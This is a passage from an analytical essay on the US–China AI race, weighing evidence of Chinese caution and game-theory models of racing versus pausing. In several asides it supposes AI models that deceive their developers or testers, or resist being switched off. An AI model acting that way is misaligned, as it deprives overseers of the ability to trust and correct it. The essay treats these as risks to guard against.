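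The speech had an obvious diplomatic purpose. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, presents it as a challenge to American dominance of AI. Xi used it to promote a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai and complained about countries that stretch national security too far, presumably with American chip controls in mind. He may have been sincere about control, but he had good reasons to give much the same speech even if he wasn't.

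*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents differing impressions of what Chinese developers think, from people who visited the same conference. Alvin Wang Graylin found that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. He was told that regulators mostly care about information security and political content. He expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support in China, and thinks cooperation against hackers and terrorists is more likely.

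Paul Triolo was much more impressed. He describes a growing network of institutions that test advanced AI. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains large models itself, has built a system that runs hundreds of tests on Chinese and foreign models. Researchers in Beijing have developed tests for autonomous behaviour and for catastrophic and existential risks. Triolo concludes that China has decided that advanced AI needs dedicated safety institutions and is now working out how to divide the work.

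These accounts are compatible because Triolo mostly describes institutes and universities, whereas Graylin describes the companies most likely to build dangerous models. Even Triolo acknowledges that there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to companies' unreleased models, or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Someone estimating r should probably give more weight to Graylin's findings, because safety researchers can lower a country's risk only if its developers listen to them.

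Some Chinese AI companies have made voluntary safety commitments. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed the international commitments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set that December. DeepSeek also published safety tests of its R1 model in 2025, but these mostly measured whether the model would produce harmful material and how easily users could trick it into doing so. A model could do well on such tests and still resist being switched off. The public evidence suggests that concern about misalignment is real among some Chinese researchers, increasingly acceptable among officials, and weak inside most of the companies.

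### Whether China would give up speed for safety

The Chinese government has shown that it can make AI companies wait. The search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but couldn't release it to the public until months later, after regulators had finished their rules for generative AI and given it a licence. ChinaTalk's sceptic reports that licensing takes some companies several months. Before these rules, the authorities had held back the whole technology industry for years, so Beijing has more power over its developers than Washington usually has over American ones.

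It used that power mainly to control what chatbots say. The 2023 rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". Under the accompanying national standard, companies must check this by preparing at least 2,000 test questions and showing that the model refuses nearly all of those it shouldn't answer. A model could meet these requirements and still deceive its developers whenever it expects to gain by doing so.

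A licence for public release also does not slow work inside the laboratory. If loss of control were most likely to begin with an unreleased model that does AI research, the Chinese process might not cover that model. The same is true of any country's rule that applies only at release.

Optimists can still point out that a government which already has a register of models, a testing standard and the power to refuse permission could add tests for loss of control fairly quickly. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina forum, expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI, though the believer in ChinaTalk's debate calls this diplomatic rhetoric.

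Evidence also suggests that China would resist a delay that set its companies back. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Loke says that the State Council, China's cabinet, told regulators to act lightly and avoid deterring good-faith innovation. She means this as praise, and Chinese models did improve quickly under the rules. But a government that wants regulation never to hold companies back hasn't shown that it would accept a slower pace. Laboratory staff told Graylin that they already find the rules burdensome, and several argued that companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on safety.

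China's support for open-weight models is another reason for doubt. A developer can't withdraw a model's weights after publishing them, even if somebody later finds a danger. Xi again encouraged open source in July. Schaefer sees a commercial and strategic motive, since open source gives China a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. That chance would be hard to give up for safety, although nobody has yet shown that the models released so far could escape human control.

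There seems to be no clear public example of China delaying a powerful model because it might be misaligned. This is only slight evidence that China isn't cautious, because until recently its models were probably too weak for the question to arise. China has moved slowly in some respects, but that isn't evidence of caution, because the cause was a lack of chips.

### The same questions about the United States

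An analyst in Beijing could study American policy in the same way. The leading American companies say they are building AGI, spend far more on it than Chinese companies, and openly plan to automate AI research. The AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The analyst would probably conclude from this that America is racing to superintelligence.

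A more careful analyst would also find reasons to doubt that the US government is fully committed to reaching superintelligence first. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, one of the White House's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks defined victory as getting the world to run on American technology, which sounds similar to China's hopes for its open models. Rendall and colleagues note that the US has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. A government set on getting to superintelligence first would be very unlikely to do this.

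| Question | What an American analyst might see in China | What a Chinese analyst might see in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Is it aiming at superintelligence? | Several companies want AGI, while the government mostly wants AI throughout the economy | The leading companies want it, while officials want dominance but disagree about whether AGI is near |
| Does it take misalignment seriously? | The president has mentioned loss of control, but most laboratories treat safety as compliance | Some company leaders and many researchers warn about it, but the administration has shown little concern |
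| Would it give up speed for safety? | Regulators delay releases to control content | The president revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day, and officials oppose rules that might slow companies |

On misalignment, the Chinese analyst would see that American researchers have done much of the work on the problem. But Rendall and colleagues also cite mass dismissals in early 2025 that removed many of the federal employees working on AI, including on its safety. The analyst might dismiss American executives' warnings as marketing, since the executives keep building the systems they warn about. American companies also have safety records, but one company's good behaviour doesn't establish what its government would do.

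People in China do draw such conclusions. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, just after the Action Plan came out, at which a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Many Americans would consider these conclusions unfair because they know people in their own government and laboratories who are sincerely worried, but Chinese officials presumably know such people in theirs too.

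### Why the estimates stay contested

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people said whom they meant by China. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian recommends asking what people mean by AGI and who they mean by China before asking how seriously China takes it. Xi, the industry ministry, DeepSeek and a robotics professor can give different answers. A reader who looks at DeepSeek's founder will find a race, but there is no sign of one in the AI+ Initiative, China's national plan for spreading AI through the economy, which never mentions AGI.

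Secrecy is a deeper problem because outsiders can't see the facts that matter most for r, namely what a laboratory found in its private tests and what its managers did next. Outsiders can read speeches and test published models, but they usually see only short official summaries of the Politburo's discussions.

Public statements don't solve this, because a reckless rival can make them almost as easily as a cautious one. Suppose someone thinks China is equally likely to be cautious, with a misalignment risk of 10%, or reckless, with a risk of 60%. Their average estimate of r is 35%. If they set v at 0.8 and use the base case for the other inputs, their break-even risk is 24%. The next table uses made-up probabilities to show how much different observations should change their estimates.

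| Observation | Its chance if China is cautious | Its chance if China is reckless | New chance that China is cautious | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech about keeping AI under control | 90% | 80% | 53% | 23% |
| A binding rule that blocks models which fail loss-of-control tests | 40% | 5% | 89% | 16% |
| No such rule | 60% | 95% | 39% | 26% |

The rule is strong evidence of caution because it would require a reckless government to give up something it wants, while the speech is very weak evidence because such a government would probably give it too. Not having the rule is only modest evidence of recklessness, since even a cautious government might not have adopted one yet. People who assign different probabilities will interpret the same speech differently, and there have been no past superintelligence races to check their probabilities against.

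For a similar reason, China's content rules are ambiguous evidence of caution. They show that the government can restrain its companies, so it could act quickly on misalignment if it became worried. But a government that feared dissent and cared nothing about misalignment would have written the same rules, so counting them as safety regulation would overestimate China's caution.

Many analysts also have an interest in the answer. American AI companies and military contractors benefit when China looks threatening. People who want an international agreement need China to seem reasonable, since nobody would sign a treaty with a country that was sure to cheat. Chinese companies told Graylin that American chip restrictions make AI less safe, but they also want the restrictions lifted. Transformer, which criticises groups that encouraged the race story, discloses that its main funder, Coefficient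 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of them. These interests don't prove the analysts wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence that the analysts didn't choose.

Finally, people tend to judge a rival by what it could do and their own side by what it intends. Many Americans would not accept Xi's promise to keep AI under human control as proof of anything. Yet under the plan to build a lead and then use it for safety work, China and everyone else would have to accept an American promise of the same kind. A consistent analyst would either give both promises some credit or demand binding commitments from both countries.

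### Three past estimates of a rival

The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, worried that Germany would build a weapon first. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. Germany did have a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided against the huge industrial effort a bomb would have needed. The Allies didn't know this, and the American project grew to employ more than 100,000 people.

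In November 1944 an American intelligence team captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Manhattan Project physicist, left around that time because his reason for joining, the fear of a German bomb, was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The fear had been reasonable, since Germany had excellent physicists and a head start. But by the time the Allies learned that they had no competitor, the project had other purposes.

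The second overestimate came after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. American officials feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. Early that year, American intelligence agencies had officially estimated that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation because he believed in the gap, later wrote that the true number was four, which was fewer than the United States had.

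In his 2022 essay *Are You Really in a Race?*, Haydn Belfield tells the stories of Szilárd and Ellsberg. Both helped their country prepare for nuclear war because they believed a dangerous enemy was ahead, and both later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Belfield wants people who worry about AI to check that there is a race before they join it.

A country can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate its rival's caution, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. The United States gave up its own offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed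 at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but they didn't learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet scientists also misjudged their rival. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly cheating as well. So even the one rival that did break its promise was partly responding to cheating that wasn't happening.

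We can't tell from three hand-picked cases how often countries misjudge their rivals, but the cases do suggest which facts are easier to learn. Satellites can photograph missiles on their launch sites, while a biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine factory. With AI, other countries will probably notice a giant data centre because it uses so much power and equipment, but they can't see from a satellite photograph whether the people inside stop when a safety test fails. American analysts should therefore be more confident about how much computing power China is concentrating than about how carefully Chinese developers would use it.

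### What would change an estimate

Statements are easy to make, so the most informative observations are actions that require sacrifice, especially ones that a reckless rival would avoid. ChinaTalk says it would reconsider its verdict if the government or major investors began radically centralising resources while changing their public tone. That would be evidence about China's aims, but evidence about its caution would have to come from how regulators and developers treat dangerous models.

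| Observation | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| The government moves chips and researchers from many companies into one AGI project | China is more likely to be aiming at superintelligence |
| Leaders set a date for reaching AGI, as they do for other national targets | China is more likely to be aiming at superintelligence |
| New data centres go mostly to hospitals, factories and public services | China is less likely to be aiming at superintelligence |
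| An evaluator gains the legal right to test unreleased models and stop their use | China is more cautious |
| A company holds back a profitable model because it deceived its testers, and explains why | China is more cautious |
| China accepts foreign inspection, or reports its own accidents in a form that others can check | China is more cautious |
| Regulators drop safety tests so that companies can catch up | China is less cautious |
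| A developer publishes the weights of a model that its own tests found dangerous | China is less cautious |
| Two or three years pass after Xi's speech without binding rules on loss of control | China is somewhat less cautious |

Some events that will attract attention should change the estimate much less. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that China was considering tighter controls on the export of its most advanced models. If the government adopts these controls, some people will call them a safety measure and others a sign that the race has begun. They could also be an ordinary attempt to stop foreigners from copying valuable technology, which is how the United States explains some of its own controls. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know whether the rules also restrict dangerous models inside China. If they apply only to foreigners, they show that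 Beijing considers the models valuable but give almost no evidence about whether it fears losing control of them.

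## How the answer changes when the rival responds

The break-even calculation held the rival's behaviour fixed, but a real rival will see at least some of what the home side does and may change its plans. If the home side slows down, the rival might slow down too because it has less to fear, or speed up because it has a better chance of winning. The next table uses invented figures for each response and keeps the other inputs at their base values.

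| Rival's response when the home side slows | Chance that the home side still builds first | Rival's misalignment risk | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries on as before | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| It slows down too | 80% | 15% | 14% |
| It speeds up and takes more risks | 40% | 40% | 59% |

A home side that estimates a 30% risk of misalignment if it races should slow down if it knows the rival will also slow down, and race if it knows the rival won't. If it is unsure whether the rival will slow down or speed up, slowing down is better when the chance that the rival also slows down is above about 72%.

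Game theory is the study of choices like these, where each side's best action depends on what the other does. Its main tool is the equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing only its own.

### Whether racing provokes racing

Supporters of racing often argue that the rival is already racing, so the home side's choice hardly affects the danger. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider as an objection to their own view, joining the race adds only a little risk and greatly reduces the chance that the opponent gains a decisive strategic advantage. They reply that no country is certain to race, and that a country is substantially less likely to race if its opponent holds back. They also deny that a race to AGI is under way. If they are right, a country that races because it thinks its rival is racing could start one.

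Political scientists call this mechanism the security dilemma. Gan takes the idea from Robert Jervis, who wrote in 1978 that a country's efforts to protect itself can provoke a response that leaves both sides worse off. The dilemma is worst when other countries can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. An American lead meant for safety work would look to Beijing much like one meant for domination.

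If the rival responds in this way, holding back can be the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version of the race argument, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. If China were certain to race when America did, America would get 2 by racing. It would do better by holding back if the chance that China would then hold back too was above two thirds. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs, which count the benefits of cooperation, the chance only has to be above 20%. The usual conclusion that both sides must race assumes that they choose at the same moment, without seeing what the other does.

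How strongly China would respond is uncertain. American talk of a race has probably made it harder to argue for safety rules in China, as a participant at the 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained. There is less evidence that China would match American restraint. Restraint has failed to reassure a rival in the past, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to keep up with the most advanced AI whatever Washington does, so provocation and reassurance would probably affect the government more than the companies.

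### Competition for first place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

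A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster. So 1 − e corresponds to v, the value of a safe rival win. μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, a team gains little by cutting safety because the most skilful team usually wins.

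Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when:

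s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. More teams or more enmity means less safety, and a greater role for skill means more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
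|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to gamble, because it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it, so a close race is dangerous. This formalizes the idea of spending the lead. It supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead leaves more room for safety, but it also means that less hostility would let a leader with the same lead take more care.

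More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Countries may still have reason to measure each other's progress, because they would need that information to check any agreement between them. The teams in this model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy interferes with building trust. Tan, whose own model comes later, thinks the effect of reliable monitoring would depend on the stage of the race. A leader who could see that its rival was far behind would have time for safety work, but a follower might rush out an unsafe system if it saw that its rival was about to finish.

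Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, also studied developers who gain speed by ignoring safety, but assumed that developers copy whatever behaviour is succeeding around them. In their model, a developer that always ignores safety works s times as fast (s here is a speed, not a safety level) but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. When the final prize is close, developers as a group do better with safe development if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/s, but they come to favour it on their own only if the chance is above 1 − 1/(3s).

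If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, taking risks is better for everyone. Above 78%, developers become careful without regulation. Rules are needed only in between, where developers keep taking risks that make the group worse off. A setback in this model is much milder than human extinction, so the percentages don't apply directly to misalignment. But they show that whether a race makes the group worse off depends on the level of risk.

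### When mutual restraint is stable

Two countries that both prefer restraint may still race, depending on the payoffs. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND Corporation report, models two identical countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. Exactly one gets there first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers harm from loss of control, misuse and war.

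Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. The next table shows the expected payoffs for a small and a large loss from a catastrophe.

| Payoff to one country | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline path | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It stays on the baseline path alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When c is 10, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, it is a coordination game, with the same structure as the stag hunt, and mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. The game changes when c exceeds:

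(0.5 − x)(A − B)

Abraham and colleagues say that cooperation becomes more stable once the costs exceed the first-mover advantage. Strictly, the costs only have to exceed the part of that advantage that a country expects to gain by accelerating, which is 24 out of 80 in the example.

A coordination game still requires trust. A country should stay on the baseline path only if the chance that its rival will do so is above 24/c. This threshold is 60% when c is 40 and 10% when c is 240, so the countries need less trust when the catastrophe is larger. But a country that is certain its rival will accelerate should accelerate too, however large c is, because in this model it incurs c either way. Abraham and colleagues list this as a limitation, since two countries accelerating could well be more dangerous than one.

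Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach the coordination game by a different route and call it a trust dilemma. They start with two assumptions that might motivate a race: superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and states put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous, because a race undermines liberal democracy and raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control.

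*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* adds that the fear of losing can't by itself turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival has really stopped, there is no race to lose, and a country only has to compare building alone with nobody building. The fear still matters because it determines how sure a country must be that the rival has stopped. This argument doesn't apply to Abraham and colleagues' model, where careful countries still build AGI and one of them finishes second.

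Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round there is a probability p that nobody develops AGI, and the game continues. A country that accelerates gains an advantage for one round, after which its rival notices and both accelerate permanently. If the countries earn the same profits from ordinary AI on either path, the inequality in their report simplifies to a rule that restraint is stable when:

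c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

With c at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if they choose only once. With repeated choices, restraint is stable if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 42%. A round is roughly the time it takes to notice cheating and respond, so faster detection makes restraint easier to sustain. An agreement that holds while AGI is years away could fail when AGI is months away, because each country might hope to finish before the other could react.

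If careful development earns both countries more profit on the way to AGI than a mutual race would, they have another reason to continue, but if it earns them less, restraint is harder. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the steps before AGI and finds that risks that accumulate over those steps could create conditions for cooperation.

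### Pausing alone and pausing together

Roussel and colleagues model a pause, which they assume is perfectly safe. Two countries each choose to race or pause, and several variables determine their chances and payoffs:

| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far one country is ahead, with 0 meaning that they are equal |
| Winner's advantage (W) | How much better winning is than a safe loss, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (winner takes all) |
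| Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) | How bad losing control is, as a multiple of how good a safe win is |
| Technological uncertainty (σ) | How unpredictable the contest is |
| Safety level (s) | Chance that the winner keeps control: 100% if it paused, 85% if it raced |

If both countries choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If only one country races, racing multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. When σ is 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5 times.

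If two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win and there is no catastrophe from losing control of AI. A country that breaks the pause raises its chance of a safe win to 69.5% but creates a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. The gain of 19.5 percentage points is about 1.6 times the added risk, so the country should keep the pause if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a win would be good.

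Pausing alone is a much worse trade-off. If both countries race, each has a 42.5% chance of a safe win, and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one country then pauses alone, its chance of a safe win falls to 18.2%, but the chance of catastrophe falls only to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. The country gives up about 24 percentage points of its chance of a safe win to reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than three, which is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

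The appendix gives these thresholds as formulas. For a country that loses with probability L when both choose the same policy:

- It pauses if the other pauses when C ≥ [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))L − 1.
- It pauses even if the other races when C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)L − 1.

With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both race, and the thresholds separate:

| How bad losing control must be (C) | Equal countries | Leader | Laggard |
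|---|---|---|---|
| To pause if the other pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.6 |
| To pause even if the other races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16 |

The leader can pause alone and will probably still win. The laggard would keep racing against a racing leader until C reached about 16. But a leader that thought losing control was that bad would already have paused, and the laggard stops racing against a paused leader once C is above 3.6.

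Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to define four "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. In Trust, both would pause if each expected the other to, but they might also end up racing. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. Two equal countries are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. When the gap is 0.2, they are in Preemption when C is below 1.4, in Subversion when it is between 1.4 and 3.6, and in Safe Harmony above that.

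These figures depend on how much winning matters and how predictable the race is. The thresholds for two equal countries fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9 if W falls to 0.7, or to 0.8 and 2.2 if W stays at 1 and σ rises to 0.2. Greater uncertainty encourages pausing because, in this model, it makes racing less effective at improving a country's odds.

When the risk from racing rises from 15% to 50%, the case for pausing alone weakens, and its threshold rises from 8.9 to about 73. This happens because Roussel and colleagues use one number, 1 − s, for both the danger of racing and the speed it provides. At 50%, racing is so much faster that a country that pauses alone has less than a 1% chance of winning and can hardly affect the outcome. If the risk rose to 50% while the speed advantage stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 0.7.

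The model therefore can't be used directly to find the probability of catastrophe that justifies slowing alone. It is more useful for showing how much the conditions for a joint pause can differ from those for pausing alone. At a 50% risk, equal countries would keep a joint pause at practically any value of C, but neither would pause alone unless losing control were 73 times as bad as winning is good.

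Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and that this would move the world towards a joint pause. They cite open letters, polls, the international declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This is reasonable evidence about researchers and the public, but weaker evidence about governments. One of their examples is President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked.

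### Why a larger catastrophe might not deter

Tan's bleak conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, comes from a model of the last step of a race. Two players are ready to deploy AGI, and one of them is about to. The AGI has value V and is aligned with probability π. If it is aligned, the player that deploys it gets most of V and the other gets a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If it is misaligned, both players lose D. Deploying costs I. The payoffs are:

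- For the player that deploys: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- For the other player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it disappears when a player compares them. Suppose V is 50, π is 80%, S is 0 and I is 10:

| | D = 200 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from deploying first | −10 | −170 |
| Payoff from letting the rival deploy | −40 | −200 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 30 | 30 |

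Both options are bad, but deploying first is better by the same amount in each column. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which a player deploys even though it expects a loss. It runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when D is 200, and extends to 262.5 when D is 1,000. In this version of the model, a worse catastrophe makes more of the deployments irrational for the two players jointly, but it doesn't make either player more likely to deploy.

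Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that decides not to start a nuclear war normally survives, so the harm a war would do counts only against striking first, and the more destructive a war would be, the more it deters. A player that decides not to deploy AGI has no such protection if its rival deploys it.

The catastrophe stops cancelling out if one player thinks it is more careful than the other. It then adds D times the difference in safety to that player's advantage from going first. Tan calls this added amount the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only 70%, the premium is 20 when D is 200 and 100 when D is 1,000. The people most worried about catastrophe would then have the strongest reason to race. If each side believes it is the safer one, both will hurry, and at least one of them will be wrong. The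 formula also implies, though Tan doesn't discuss this, that a player who thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to let the rival go first, and that a larger catastrophe makes this reason stronger.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI accident, would not slow the race by itself. It might convince both sides that D was larger, but D doesn't affect their choice, and if each side trusted its own safety work more, both would speed up. The accident would help only if it led to rules that changed the payoffs. For example, a developer might have to deposit money that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. To deter dangerous deployment fully, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, and Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay this for a global disaster. But a smaller deposit would still make early deployment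 less attractive.

### Why the models disagree

Tan says the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues arises because they model countries before a race begins, when each can still choose restraint, whereas Tan models a race already under way. This explanation is mostly right. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the catastrophe affects the decision only because both countries might hold back. If the rival is certain to accelerate, c disappears from their comparison, just as D disappears from Tan's, and accelerating is always better.

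Tan's assumption that second place is worth nothing matters less than it seems to. It does make players more eager to deploy. With the figures above and D at 200, the follower would need to get about 44% of the value of AGI before players waited as long as would be best for both together. But as long as the follower's share is below half, the point at which a player deploys still doesn't depend on D. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the winner takes all in their main example, and there a bigger catastrophe does deter players.

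Tan's result depends most on the assumption that waiting doesn't reduce the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses while its rival races might still win, and if it does, the AI is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by a few percentage points, which is enough to make the size of the catastrophe matter. The same change would undo Tan's result. If letting the rival go first lowered the chance of catastrophe by just two percentage points, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 30 to 26 when D is 200, to 10 when D is 1,000, and to zero when D is 1,500.

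The cancellation is therefore fragile. If waiting lowers the total chance of catastrophe even slightly, a bad enough catastrophe is a decisive reason to wait. If waiting raises that chance because the rival is more reckless, a worse catastrophe is a reason to race. Many people think extinction would be thousands of times worse than losing a race, so for them even a very small effect in either direction could settle the question.

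In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone greatly reduces the risk, to 29%. If the follower also pauses for those 12 months, the risk falls only slightly further, to 27%. The follower's cooperation matters more in longer pauses, because a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months loses its lead, while a joint pause can continue. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

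Different models could fit the same race at different times. While AGI is years away and each side can see and respond to what the other does, the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues seems to describe the race best. A leader with months to spare is closer to the position Roussel and colleagues describe. Tan's model fits the last weeks of a close race, when too little time remains for useful safety work.

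### Evidence that would help choose between them

We could learn a lot by measuring how much speed a developer gains by being less careful, which probably differs between kinds of restraint. If safety testing adds only about 1% to the cost of training a model, as laboratory staff told Scott Alexander, a country that skipped it would hardly improve its chance of being first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, if skipping tests raised that chance from 50% to 51%, mutual testing would be stable whenever c was above 0.8, rather than above 24. A year-long pause would slow a country down much more, so two countries could be in a coordination game over testing and a prisoner's dilemma over a pause.

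The case for restraint would be stronger if American companies delayed a major training run and Chinese companies then delayed theirs, and weaker if the Chinese companies sped up. Either reaction would be hard to interpret, because a Chinese company might slow down for lack of chips or speed up for commercial reasons. We would learn more from many small changes of pace than from one large one, especially if the rival responded soon after each.

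A serious accident would test Tan's prediction. If two closely matched developers both came to see AI as more dangerous after an accident, and both slowed down before any new rules forced them to, that would be good evidence that the size of the catastrophe does affect their choices. A slowdown by a developer with a large lead would be much weaker evidence, because Tan accepts that a leader with no close rival can be careful.

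It would also help to know whether followers could still catch up during an intelligence explosion. If they could, finishing second would still be quite valuable, and there would be less reason to hurry.

### What the models leave out

All four main models end when somebody builds the first AI, so they leave out the danger that the loser later builds a misaligned AI. In a comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, its author notes that this danger could make a mutual pause the only equilibrium when the risk is high enough.

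None of these models allows the leader's progress to speed up the follower. If the United States raced, China would also move faster through imitation and theft, even if Beijing didn't respond. This weakens the case for racing and reduces the disadvantage of slowing down. The models also leave out attacks on a rival's data centres, which could stop a race or lead to war.

Each player is a single decision-maker, although a real government has to deal with companies, voters and its own agencies. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American president, who must win elections every four years and may prefer a policy that helps now over one that is better for the country later. Two governments could therefore fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both countries, or a company could break one that both governments wanted.

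Most importantly, the two sides may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Tan lets each side think it is the safer one, but otherwise the players in these models agree about the danger. Suppose the home side in Abraham and colleagues' example thinks c is 40 and its rival thinks c is 10. The rival will accelerate whatever the home side does. The home side knows this, so it accelerates too, even though it would gladly have joined a mutual slowdown. Restraint therefore depends on the less worried government, and evidence that convinced it of the danger would do more to make restraint possible than evidence that made the other government more worried.

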